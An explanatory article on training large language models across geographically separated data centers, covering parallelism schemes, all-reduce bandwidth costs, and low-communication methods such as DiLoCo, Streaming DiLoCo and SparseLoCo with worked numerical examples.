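# Low-communication and multi-datacenter training across geographically scattered accelerators

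## Why does training usually need all its chips in one place?

Low-communication training and multi-datacenter training are ways to train one large AI model on chips in different places, sometimes thousands of kilometers apart. Usually, a model is trained on a single cluster of thousands of accelerators (the GPUs and TPUs that do the arithmetic of AI) in one building or campus, which constantly exchange data over very fast links. These clusters are hard to keep expanding because of the electric power they need. The research group Epoch AI projects in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* that training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the head of the largest US utility thought that even 5 gigawatts at one location would take some work. This has led to interest in spreading a training run over several sites. A site is one data center or campus,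 with fast links inside it and slower links to other sites.

Developers can train a model across distant sites by keeping the chips in constant exchange and laying private fiber between the sites. They can also make the chips exchange results far less often, as in DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind. The need for either approach depends on how much data the chips exchange in one training step and how often they exchange it.

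### A training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) puts current models at around a trillion parameters and their training text at around ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes that text in batches, with one training step per batch.

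*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook account of a training step. In the forward pass, the model reads the batch and predicts each next token. The loss is a single number that measures how far those predictions are from the actual text. The backward pass then works back through the layers from the loss to compute the gradient, one number per parameter that measures how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. A batch of one to ten million tokens rarely fits in memory at once, so the chips process it in pieces and add up the gradients. Finally, the optimizer applies a fixed rule that turns the gradients into small adjustments to every parameter, and the next step starts from the new weights.

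The gradient is as large as the model, and in the standard method no chip can start the next step until the update is done.

No single chip has enough memory to train a model with a trillion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the weights alone fill 2 terabytes, and Avesani and colleagues estimate that training needs four to ten times that much memory in total. By that estimate, holding one working copy of the model takes 40 to 100 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each.

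### Three ways to split the work

Data parallelism copies the whole model and gives each copy a different share of the batch. Each copy computes its own gradient, the copies average their gradients, and all apply the same update, so they stay identical. This takes one exchange of data per step, about the size of the model. Training is synchronous when all accelerators combine their gradients at every step before continuing. A group of accelerators that trains its own full copy is called a learner (also called a worker, replica or island in papers).

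Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications within each layer across chips, and each chip needs the others' partial results before it can continue. The basic scheme requires four exchanges per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Avesani and colleagues work through the example of a tiny model, with 128 million parameters, on eight GPUs. Each exchange carries about 50 megabytes, and one is needed every 1.5 milliseconds of the forward pass.

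Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. One group of chips runs the early layers and sends its intermediate results to the group running the next layers. In the backward pass, gradients are sent in the opposite direction. These transfers happen less often than those in tensor parallelism but still many times per training step, and the receiving chips may be idle until the data arrives.

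Tensor parallelism therefore needs by far the fastest links. *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (2024) lists both pipeline and data parallelism as good candidates for links between data centers. In *ScaleAcross Explorer* (2026), Li, Golden and colleagues at Meta found that the better choice depends on the model. They connected two groups of chips by links with a sixteenth of the bandwidth the chips could have used. For a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token, using data parallelism across these links was 28% faster. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster, because the gradient grows with the number of sub-networks and the intermediate results do not.

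Meta's production jobs keep tensor parallelism inside one zone of a building, run pipeline parallelism between zones, and run only data parallelism between buildings. Llama 3 trained on 16,000 GPUs in a single building, and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. "One place" can now mean several buildings, though the ones used for Llama 4 are fairly close together.

### All-reduce, and the price of one step

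Machines average their gradients with an all-reduce, in which each starts with its own numbers and ends with the average. In the simplest version, each machine sends all its numbers to every other machine. The ring version sends much less data.

Sites can sum their gradients by passing pieces around a circle. Each of the n sites cuts its gradient into n equal pieces and sends one to its neighbor, which adds its own matching piece and passes the sum along. After n−1 passes, each site holds one finished piece, summed over all sites. The finished pieces then go around the circle for another n−1 passes, until every site has all of them. In total, each site sends 2(n−1) pieces, each 1/n the size of the model, or 2(n−1)/n times the model's size.

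A better schedule would not reduce this traffic. Patarasuk and Yuan proved that in any all-reduce, some participant must send at least that much, a result that appears in *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023). Reducing traffic requires sending fewer bits per number or synchronizing less often.

Suppose a model with one trillion parameters is trained at 8 sites, with 10 seconds of computation per step. One gradient at 16 bits per parameter is 16,000 gigabits. The ring factor for 8 sites is 2 × 7/8 = 1.75, so each site sends 28,000 gigabits per step and receives the same amount. The number of chips at a site does not affect this amount, because the chips can first average their gradients over fast local links and then send a single copy of the result to other sites.

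Assume for now that communication is blocking, meaning that the chips wait while the data travels. Compute utilization is the share of time the chips spend computing, here 10 seconds divided by the sum of 10 seconds and the transfer time.

| Bandwidth per site, each way | Transfer time per step | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 47 minutes | 0.4% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 280 seconds | 3% |
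| 1 terabit per second | 28 seconds | 26% |
| 2.8 terabits per second | 10 seconds | 50% |
| 25 terabits per second | 1.1 seconds | 90% |
| 277 terabits per second | 0.1 seconds | 99% |

The top row is Epoch AI's figure for an ordinary enterprise internet connection. The bottom row exceeds the full capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable, which Epoch AI gives as 200 terabits per second. Going from 50% to 90% takes nine times as much bandwidth, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies that by eleven.

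The assumption that communication blocks computation overstates the bandwidth needed. Real systems start sending the gradient of the last layers while the backward pass is still working on the earlier ones, so part of the transfer adds no time. The assumption of ten seconds of computation per step understates the bandwidth needed. Bigger batches would lengthen the step, but beyond a certain size the model learns very little from the extra tokens. Epoch AI puts that limit at about 1.1 billion tokens for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run on 2,000 trillion tokens. That run needs 1.8 million steps, so finishing in 100 days leaves less than 5 seconds for each. With 5 seconds of computation in the running example, every bandwidth in the table doubles for the same utilization.

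### Bandwidth and distance

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, and latency is how long the data takes to arrive. The postal analogy in *Compute at Scale* (2023) is a good one: latency is the time a letter spends in the mail, bandwidth the number of words that fit in it. Papavasileiou and colleagues write the time for one message as the sum of two terms, message size divided by bandwidth and distance divided by the speed of the signal. Light in standard fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so it needs 0.5 milliseconds for 100 km and 25 milliseconds for 5,000 km, one way. More money buys more bandwidth, but it does little about the second term. (Hollow-core fiber, in which the light travels mostly through air, cuts the delay by about a third.)

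Distance hardly matters in the running example. The ring takes 14 passes, so placing neighboring sites 100 km apart would add 7 milliseconds of travel time to each step. Even an unrealistic 5,000 km between neighbors would add only 0.35 seconds and lower utilization on the 25-terabit links from 90% to 87%. Distance also matters little in Epoch AI's design, in which 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber synchronize a 72-trillion-parameter model in about 220 milliseconds. Travel accounts for 24 of those milliseconds, and nearly all the rest is spent pushing the data into the links, even at 6,000 terabits per second.

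Tensor parallelism would be impractical over the same distances. In the eight-GPU example, the chips compute for 1.5 milliseconds between exchanges. Splitting them between two sites 100 km apart would add at least 0.5 milliseconds to each exchange. At 5,000 km, the added delay would be 25 milliseconds, and the chips would sit idle about 94% of the time even with unlimited bandwidth.

Distance can also slow data parallelism if the software splits the gradient into many small messages and waits for each. Papavasileiou and colleagues simulated two data centers with a total of 8,192 GPUs, training a 175-billion-parameter model and synchronizing layer by layer. At 1,000 km, training on the faster of two GPU types took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km. Doubling the bandwidth in a smaller configuration raised the share of time spent computing by less than one percentage point. A 100-megabyte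 message on their 100-gigabyte-per-second link takes 1 millisecond to send and 5 to travel 1,000 km, so more bandwidth can save at most 1 of the 6 milliseconds. The simulation comes from the fiber maker Corning and treats each data center as one giant GPU. The 26-fold slowdown is best attributed to waiting on many small messages over a long distance, since the same delay barely slows Epoch AI's design, which sends a few very large ones.

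### Three losses that multiply

Clusters lose time to hardware failures as well as to waiting for the network. Goodput is the share of allocated machine time that goes into useful training steps, after failures and restarts. A single dead chip can stop an entire synchronous job, so goodput falls as clusters grow. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, or about one failure across the cluster every 26 seconds. A synchronous job that could shrink and continue on the surviving chips reached 58% goodput, compared with 88% for eight learners that did not wait for one another.

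The remaining loss is in statistical efficiency, which is how much a method learns from a given number of tokens, compared with synchronous training on the same tokens. If a method needs 105 tokens to reach the loss that synchronous training reaches with 100, its statistical efficiency is about 95%. Papers seldom report this percentage. Instead, they compare benchmark scores for models trained both ways on the same tokens. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team's 5-billion-parameter model, for example, averaged 69.8 on text tests against 70.1 for synchronous training, with no failures in either run. A score gap like that does not convert directly into lost tokens.

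The three losses compound. Suppose a company allocates 10,000 chips for 100 days, or one million chip-days. With 80% goodput, 800,000 chip-days go into training steps. With 90% compute utilization, the chips spend 720,000 of those computing. With 95% statistical efficiency, the result is equivalent to 684,000 chip-days of ideal synchronous training, or 68% of the allocation.

Multiplying the three figures also shows why a method that learns less per token can be worth considering. If links of 1 terabit per second connect the 8 sites of the running example and goodput is 80%, synchronous training, with its 26% utilization, delivers about 21% of the ideal. A method that almost never waits but learns only 80% as much per token would deliver 64%. (That 80% for learning is invented, and the size of the real loss is disputed.) A paper that reports only one of the three figures can make nearly any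 method look good. Combining the figures also takes care, because papers define them differently. In one of the Decoupled DiLoCo Team's runs on mixed chip types, goodput was already reduced by the time fast learners spent waiting for slow ones, so multiplying by a utilization figure that includes the same waiting would count it twice.

### The chips that serve users

A serving fleet is the set of accelerators a company uses to answer users' requests, a task called inference. Each request needs only enough chips to hold the model and is independent of the others, so two sites can serve the same model without exchanging anything. The company can therefore put chips wherever it finds power, and keep some near its customers for services that need quick connections, such as voice assistants. Being close matters less for long written answers, because 25 milliseconds of fiber delay is small compared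 with the time the model takes to write. Epoch AI found no gas plant in its US survey with more than about 800 megawatts to spare, but 23 with at least 300 each, and it notes that utilities often prefer several moderate customers to one enormous one. User demand also fluctuates far more than the load of a training run, so part of the fleet may be idle at quiet hours. Those idle chips are scattered, their number changes through the day, and the links between them were not sized to carry 28,000 gigabits every ten seconds.

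## How does DiLoCo train with so little communication?

In the running example, synchronous training requires every site to send 28,000 gigabits every ten seconds. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, sends the same amount only once every 500 steps or so. Between those exchanges, each learner trains its own copy of the model independently. It is not obvious that eight separately trained copies will combine into one good model. The methods for combining them grew out of work on mobile phones.

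### Averaging weights instead of gradients

A Google team wanted to train models on the text and photos on people's phones without collecting that data. Phones upload slowly (the team assumed at most 1 megabyte per second), so sending a gradient at every step was impractical. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) builds on a property of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer. SGD multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. If several copies of a model start with the same weights and each takes one SGD step on its own data, averaging their new weights gives exactly the same model as averaging their gradients and then taking one step.

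Synchronous SGD is equivalent to averaging weights after every step, so a natural way to reduce communication is to average less often. In federated averaging, each phone takes many steps before sending its weights to a server, which averages them and sends back the result. This is no longer equivalent to synchronous SGD, because after the first step the copies compute their gradients at different weights. Even so, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronous SGD.

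On evenly mixed data, the same method is called local SGD. Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that it learns as much per gradient as synchronous training if the sync interval H grows no faster than √(T/(Kb)), where T is the number of steps, K the number of learners and b the batch size of each. Quadrupling the run length therefore allows an interval twice as long, and quadrupling the number of learners halves it. The proof covers only bowl-shaped loss functions with a single lowest point, and a language model's loss doesn't have that shape. The formula also omits constants, so it can't be used to tell whether an interval of 500 steps is too long.

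Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, rewrote the averaging step in a way that opened it up to other optimizers. If θ stands for the shared weights at the last merge and θᵢ for the weights of learner i now, the average of the θᵢ equals

θ − average of (θ − θᵢ).

Averaging the learners' weights is an SGD step with a learning rate of 1, with the average change in weights used in place of the gradient. The merge can also use a different learning rate or optimizer, so one optimizer can train each learner while another merges the results. *SlowMo* (2019) had already added momentum to the merge, an idea from BMUF (2016).

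### One round of DiLoCo

For language models, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, chose AdamW as the inner optimizer and SGD with Nesterov momentum as the outer one. AdamW is the usual optimizer for training language models. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of that gradient's square, and uses them to give every weight its own step size. A round of DiLoCo goes as follows:

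1. Every learner starts from the same shared weights θ.
2. Each learner takes H steps of AdamW on its own data and ends at its own weights θᵢ.
3. Each learner computes its outer gradient, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. An all-reduce gives every learner the average outer gradient, Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M)/M, for M learners.
5. The outer optimizer updates its momentum, b ← μb + Δ, and then the shared weights, θ ← θ − η(Δ + μb).
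6. Every learner discards its own θᵢ and begins the next round from the new θ.

The momentum b starts at zero and accumulates outer gradients, with older ones multiplied by μ each round. Adding Δ again in the last formula, next to μb, makes this Nesterov momentum. Douillard and colleagues used an outer learning rate η of 0.7 and a momentum coefficient μ of 0.9 throughout.

In Douillard and colleagues' experiments, a separate server did the outer step. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), implementations typically store the outer momentum on every learner instead. This adds no traffic, since all learners receive the same Δ and so compute the same b and θ. Each learner keeps its own AdamW running averages from one round to the next and never shares them. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing these averages too, which tripled the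 traffic without improving the model much.

Here is the first round for a model with two weights and two learners, A and B.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights θ at the start | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| Learner A after H steps | 1.800 | 1.100 |
| Learner B after H steps | 1.600 | 0.900 |
| Outer gradient of A | 0.200 | −0.100 |
| Outer gradient of B | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Average outer gradient Δ | 0.300 | 0.000 |
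| New θ with plain averaging | 1.700 | 1.000 |
| New θ with DiLoCo | 1.601 | 1.000 |

Both learners lowered the first weight, but they moved the second in opposite directions, so their changes to the second cancel. Because b was zero before this round, it now equals Δ, and the outer step on the first weight is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.399. Plain averaging would have moved that weight by 0.3.

The difference grows in later rounds. If the average outer gradient is (0.3, 0) again, b for the first weight becomes 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.57 and the step becomes 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 0.57) = 0.569. The new shared weight is 1.032, farther along than the average learner went in that round. If the same outer gradient came back forever, the step would approach 2.1, seven times the average learner's own movement. (Real outer gradients change from round to round, so the multiple is smaller in practice.)

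### Why plain averaging does worse

The 2023 team tested several outer optimizers, and SGD without momentum did poorly. The best direct measurement comes from *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), in which Horoi, Thérien and colleagues trained a 178-million-parameter model with a sync interval of 30 steps. They kept the total number of tokens the same for any number of learners, and tuned the outer learning rate separately with and without momentum. Momentum lowered the loss from 2.990 to 2.950 with 8 learners, and from 3.601 to 3.355 with 128.

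*Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the gap. It bounds the remaining error of local SGD with an outer learning rate by a sum of terms for the distance the weights still have to travel, the noise in the gradients, and the drift of the copies away from one another. A higher learning rate inside the learners shortens the distance but increases the drift in proportion to the square of that rate. A larger outer step also shortens the distance, and it does not appear in the drift term. It amplifies noise, but averaging over more learners reduces that. Plain averaging therefore wastes some of the benefit of having many learners, because the merged weights move only as far as the average copy did, even though the average is far less noisy than any single copy.

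Momentum is one way to take the larger step. Khaled and colleagues showed that a momentum coefficient μ multiplies the effective outer learning rate by 1/(1−μ), which for DiLoCo's settings gives 0.7/0.1 = 7, as in the example above. They also proved that, without gradient noise, doubling the number of merges cuts the error bound to a quarter with Nesterov momentum but only to half with plain averaging. These proofs again assume bowl-shaped losses, and SGD instead of AdamW inside the learners. But Nesterov momentum also consistently beat plain averaging in practical tests on language models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters, with AdamW inside the learners.

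The outer step helps even when there is nothing to merge. In *SNOO*, Kallusky, Rao and colleagues (2025) had a single learner take several AdamW steps, then used the difference between its new weights and the saved ones to make a Nesterov step. A 300-million-parameter model trained this way reached ordinary AdamW's final loss in 78% of the steps. DiLoCo performed best with one learner, and Kallusky and colleagues concluded that most of DiLoCo's strength comes from the Nesterov momentum.

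The size of this bonus is uncertain. In *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs*, Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues (2025) saved at most 6.3% of the steps with single-learner DiLoCo on a 160-million-parameter model, and none with 128 inner steps per round. They say the reasons for DiLoCo's success remain poorly understood, and suggest that Nesterov momentum can be understood as averaging the weights over time, which smooths out the noise of individual steps. Their method based on this idea, which averages a little at every step, saved 8.7%.

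Most papers compare DiLoCo with synchronous AdamW that has no outer step, so the gain from momentum hides part of the harm from merging rarely. In experiments by Horoi and colleagues, synchronous AdamW reached a loss of 2.881 and single-learner DiLoCo reached 2.869. DiLoCo with eight learners reached 2.950, which is 0.069 worse than synchronous AdamW and 0.081 worse than single-learner DiLoCo. A company that can train synchronously could use the outer step too.

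### Why the copies still fit together

Averaging two neural networks weight by weight usually produces a network that works badly. Two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so the average mixes unrelated units. McMahan and colleagues demonstrated this with two small models for recognizing handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the models started from different random weights, but when they started from the same random weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either model alone.

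In DiLoCo, all copies restart from the same weights every round, so they can drift apart for at most H steps. Researchers who merge fine-tuned models rely on the same effect, which they call linear mode connectivity. Models trained from a common starting point tend to stay in one valley of the loss, where the points on the straight line between them also have low loss. Horoi and colleagues describe DiLoCo as this kind of merging, repeated many times with short training in between.

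How far the copies separate depends on the learning rate as well as on H. In Stich's proof, the typical distance between a copy and the average is at most proportional to the learning rate times H, so halving the learning rate allows twice as many steps between averaging under the same bound. Training still suffers if the copies separate too far. When Horoi and colleagues raised H from 30 to 240 with eight learners, the loss rose from 2.950 to 3.008.

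Douillard and colleagues also measured how similar the learners' outer gradients were in direction. The gradients were more alike when learners took more steps between merges, though one might expect the opposite. The researchers guess that the noise of individual batches averages out over more steps, leaving the general direction that all copies share. When each learner trained on a different kind of text, the outer gradients were less alike, and the length of their average fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of learners. The average of moves in unrelated directions would shrink the same way, so much of what each learner does in a round probably cancels at the merge. This is one more reason to use an outer step that enlarges what remains.

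Even merging after every step would not reproduce synchronous training, because the identity behind federated averaging holds for SGD but not for AdamW. On its first step, AdamW moves each weight by about one learning rate in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose two learners have gradients of 3 and −1 for some weight. The average gradient is 1, so synchronous AdamW lowers the weight by one learning rate. Trained separately, one learner lowers it and the other raises it by the same amount, so the merged weight does not move. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) point to this mismatch as one source of DiLoCo's performance loss, along with the noise that remains after averaging. Splitting a fixed number of tokens among more learners gives each one smaller batches and noisier gradients, which makes both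 problems worse. Belilovsky and colleagues found that inner optimizers other than AdamW can reduce the damage considerably.

### The 2023 experiments

The original tests used models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, which are small by today's standards. The models were trained on C4, a public collection of web text, mostly with 8 learners and H = 500. The machines had 16 GPUs each and were not all in the same region. By default, a single copy trained normally for 24,000 steps, followed by 64,000 steps of DiLoCo with 128 merges. Synchronous training would have exchanged gradients at each of those 64,000 steps, so DiLoCo cut communication 500-fold. Starting DiLoCo from random weights instead raised perplexity by only about 0.1.

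Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A value of 15 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones, so lower is better. These are the main results for the 150-million-parameter model:

| Method after the first 24,000 steps | Tokens | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Synchronous, 8 times the batch size | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
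| DiLoCo, 8 learners | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One copy, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo became known for beating synchronous training on the same number of tokens, but the synchronous run may have been weaker than it needed to be. The team tuned the outer settings but not the inner ones, and a batch eight times as large often works better with a higher learning rate. The last row also shows that the same tokens could have produced a better model, given eight times as long. The DiLoCo paper acknowledges this loss of data efficiency.

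The amount of data was also unusually large. Eight learners, each taking 64,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, process 268 billion tokens in total. That is about 1,800 tokens per parameter, compared with ten for a trillion-parameter model trained on ten trillion tokens. The DiLoCo paper calls this overtraining. With so many tokens, a method that wastes some of them probably loses little, but a normal training run doesn't have this surplus.

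The team also varied the settings one at a time:

- **Sync interval.** They tried values of H from 50 to 2,000. More frequent merging gave better models, but the gains were small below 500. At H = 1,000, perplexity was 2.9% higher than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the communication.
- **Number of learners.** Perplexity fell from 15.18 with 4 learners to 15.02 with 8 and 14.91 with 16, then rose slightly to 14.96 with 64. Each learner brought its own tokens, so the run with 64 learners used 16 times as much data and computation as the run with 4, for an improvement of 1.4%.
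- **Different data at each learner.** The team sorted the text into clusters by content and gave each learner one cluster. This was the default in most of their experiments. With 8 learners, perplexity was 15.02, against 15.08 when every learner got a random mix. The random mix learned faster early on, but the difference had vanished by the end.
- **Model size.** Eight learners improved on a single copy by 4.3% at 60 million parameters and by about 7.5% at both 150 and 400 million.

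Based on the last item, the team expected DiLoCo to work even better with larger models, because their copies should interfere less when merged. They had no models above 400 million parameters to check this on, but later studies have tested it at larger scales.

The result on differing data is useful for scattered sites, since each could train on text it has nearby. The evidence on learner count is less encouraging. It suggests that 64 sites can train together without ruining the model, but that most of the additional computation didn't improve it.

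### What DiLoCo leaves unsolved

DiLoCo cuts the total traffic but not the size of each exchange. In the running example, a round with H = 500 takes 5,000 seconds (83 minutes) of computation. Each site then sends the same 28,000 gigabits as in one synchronous step, if the outer gradients also use 16 bits per parameter. In plain DiLoCo, this data is ready only when the last inner step ends, and the chips wait until the merge is complete. Spread evenly over the round, the transfer would need only 5.6 gigabits per second, which is less than an ordinary enterprise connection provides.

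| Bandwidth per site, each way | Transfer time per exchange | Utilization, synchronous | Utilization, DiLoCo with H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 gigabits per second | 83 minutes | 0.2% | 50% |
| 10 gigabits per second | 47 minutes | 0.4% | 64% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 280 seconds | 3% | 95% |
| 1 terabit per second | 28 seconds | 26% | 99% |

The improvement is large, and at 1 terabit per second the waiting hardly matters, but at lower bandwidths it becomes a problem. A 100-gigabit link would sit idle 95% of the time, then make every chip at every site wait almost five minutes at each synchronization. A link just large enough for the average traffic would keep the chips idle half the time. Raising H to 1,000 would halve the waiting per step but somewhat reduce quality. Streaming DiLoCo, Google's 2025 successor, addresses the waiting by sending the model in fragments while the chips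 keep computing.

All learners must also finish their H steps before the merge can begin, so one slow site delays the rest. The 2023 DiLoCo paper lists this as a limitation and suggests an asynchronous version as future work.

The memory requirement is harder to avoid. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, count the numbers each learner must store per parameter. Ordinary data parallelism needs three: the weight and AdamW's two running averages. DiLoCo adds the shared weight from the last merge and the outer momentum, for a total of five, 66% more. At 32 bits per number, a trillion-parameter model takes 20 terabytes per learner instead of 12. The chips use the two extra numbers only during the merge, so the host computers can hold them in their cheaper memory the rest of the time.

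The other 12 terabytes have to stay on the accelerators, which takes at least 60 chips with 200 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for the computation itself. A site with 30 idle chips therefore cannot host a learner for this model, however good its connection. DiLoCo can join sites only if each could train the model alone, though more slowly, so it doesn't help a company whose spare chips are in groups too small to hold one copy.

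## How can synchronization be spread out and hidden behind computation?

Streaming DiLoCo, which Google published in January 2025, modifies DiLoCo so that learners send the model in fragments at different times to lower the peak load on the link. The learners keep training while a fragment travels, which removes most of the waiting. They also round the numbers to 4 bits before sending them to reduce the total traffic.

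### Sending one fragment at a time

A fragment is a part of the model's weights that the learners synchronize separately. Suppose the sync interval is 100 steps and the model has two fragments. The learners merge one at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still gets 100 inner steps between merges, and the outer step works as before but updates only that fragment. Total traffic stays the same, but each exchange is half as large.

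Douillard and colleagues split a 24-layer model into 8 fragments, each made of three transformer blocks (the repeated layers that make up most of a language model) spaced evenly through the model's depth. This cut the largest exchange to an eighth of its original size. Fragments also save memory, because the accelerators need the shared weights and outer momentum only for the fragment they are merging. For a 100-billion-parameter model, this adds about 2% to memory use, compared with 66% for holding them for every fragment.

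In tests with 500 million parameters, the best version of the model to evaluate was the one whose parts had last merged at different times. Its loss was 2.67, against 2.68 for the average of the learners' current weights and 2.77 for one learner's own copy. The team also tried freezing every layer except those due for the next merge, as in FedPart, a method developed at about the same time. The loss rose from 2.67 to 3.21 because 15 of the 18 layers were not being trained at any given time.

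When fragments are made of whole blocks and there are fewer groups of blocks than steps in the sync interval, the link carries nothing at some steps and a large fragment at others. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* ignores block boundaries. It sorts the model's tensors (its separate tables of weights) by size and adds each one in turn to whichever fragment is smallest so far. This gives 24 fragments for an interval of 24 steps, so one is sent at every step. The largest fragment is at most a third bigger than it would be in the best possible packing of whole tensors. The traffic is still not perfectly even, because the token embedding table is far larger than the other tensors and fills a fragment by itself.

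Cutting across blocks did not clearly hurt the model. The 2-billion-parameter model averaged 54.4 on text tests and 37.6 on vision tests with balanced fragments, compared with 55.3 and 35.5 with whole blocks.

### Training while the fragment travels

The number of inner steps between sending a fragment and using the result is the overlap, written τ. An exchange that begins at step t goes as follows:

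1. Each learner computes the outer gradient of the fragment, sends it off, and starts the next inner step immediately.
2. For τ steps, the learner trains all its weights, including its old local copy of the traveling fragment.
3. At step t + τ, the average outer gradient should have arrived. If it has not, the learner waits.
4. The learner applies the outer step to the shared weights saved at the last merge, and puts the result in place of its local fragment.

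The last step discards the learner's changes to that fragment during the overlap. With an interval of 24 steps and an overlap of two, one in twelve local weight changes is lost. Douillard and colleagues also tried averaging the arriving fragment with the local one, to keep half of the recent work. With two learners, this helped at overlaps of ten steps or more. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that overwriting was better with more learners, probably because one learner's last few steps are then worth less than the merged result from all learners.

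In the 500-million-parameter tests, overlaps of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Simulations of a larger model showed little gain in utilization beyond 5 steps, so Douillard and colleagues recommend overlapping by no more than that. Their main experiments used an overlap of one step.

This tolerance may depend on the fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a re-test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 5-step overlap, in which the learners merged the whole model at once. With an interval of 100 steps, the loss spiked at the merges and training collapsed after about 900 steps. With an interval of 30 steps and Streaming DiLoCo's own outer learning rate, training collapsed after about 500 steps. The paper concludes that fragments are crucial for stability. A plausible reason is that merging a fragment moves only a small part of the weights back to an older position.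 If so, fragments would be useful even with plenty of bandwidth.

### How well the combination trains

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 35 million to 4 billion parameters, mostly with two learners. At 4 billion parameters and an interval of 100 steps, Streaming DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.26, against 2.25 for synchronous training. They also gave a 1-billion-parameter model up to ten times the usual number of tokens:

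| Training tokens | Loss, synchronous | Loss, 2 learners | Loss, 4 learners | Data exchanged, synchronous | Data exchanged, 2 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.73 | 441 terabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| 100 billion | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.54 | 1,767 terabytes | 4.4 terabytes |
| 250 billion | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.47 | 4,418 terabytes | 11 terabytes |

Merging every 100 steps cut traffic 100-fold, and sending 4 bits per value instead of 16 cut it another 4-fold, for a total reduction of 400-fold. The team estimates that the longest run would take 8.75 hours over a 1-gigabit link, compared with 1,097 hours for synchronous training and 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth.

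Two learners are the easiest case for any method of this kind. Four learners did worse than two at every token budget, although the gap narrowed from 0.07 to 0.02 as the budget grew. The team called the method a step toward a "distributed free lunch". The two-learner results support that description better than the four-learner results do.

### How few bits are enough?

The 4-bit format in these runs uses one bit for the sign and three for a power of two, so each outer gradient value keeps its sign but only its approximate size. Douillard and colleagues found that this did not reduce quality. Setting some of the values to zero worked clearly worse, especially when they chose those values at random.

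The Decoupled DiLoCo Team looked for the limit in 2026, with a 2-billion-parameter model and simulated hardware failures:

| Bits per value | Increase in validation loss | Average on text tests | Average on vision tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| 4 | 0.09% | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| 2 | 32% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 83% | 37.3 | 0.0 |

Quantizing to 4 bits barely hurts performance on text. The 2-point drop in vision is about as large as the differences between fragment schemes, so it may be noise. Quantizing to 2 bits makes the model unusable.

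But the rounding method causes this, and other methods do work with 2 bits. Plain rounding discards the remainder. If a weight should change by 0.3 each round and the format can express only 0 or 1, plain rounding always sends 0. With error feedback, the learner keeps the remainder and adds it to the next message. It sends 0 in the first round and carries over 0.3, then rounds 0.6 up to 1 in the second and carries over −0.4. After four rounds it has sent 1 in total, close to the correct 1.2.

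SparseLoCo, the method introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combines error feedback with Top-k sparsification, in which each learner sends only its largest changes. It stores each of those in 2 bits with no observed loss, and it outperformed DiLoCo at intervals of 15, 30, 50 and 100 steps. Simply adding Top-k to DiLoCo, with or without error feedback, made the model much worse when the learners sent only a small share of the values. SparseLoCo also drops the shared outer momentum, and the remainders that each learner carries forward partly take over its role. (Covenant-72B, a model trained over the public internet, used this method.)

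Compression also complicates the all-reduce. In a ring, sites pass along partial sums, and the sum of several 4-bit numbers no longer fits in 4 bits. Each site can instead receive one-eighth of the fragment from all the others, add the pieces at full precision, round the result, and send it back out. This keeps traffic at 1.75 times the size of the compressed data.

Sparse messages are harder to add up because each learner picks different positions. The simplest solution is for every site to receive every other site's list, so with 8 sites, each receives seven lists. Suppose the learners keep one value in 50 and use 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position, an average of 0.28 bits per parameter. One list is then 14 times smaller than the 4-bit version, but the total traffic is only 3.6 times smaller. With around 29 sites, the advantage would disappear.

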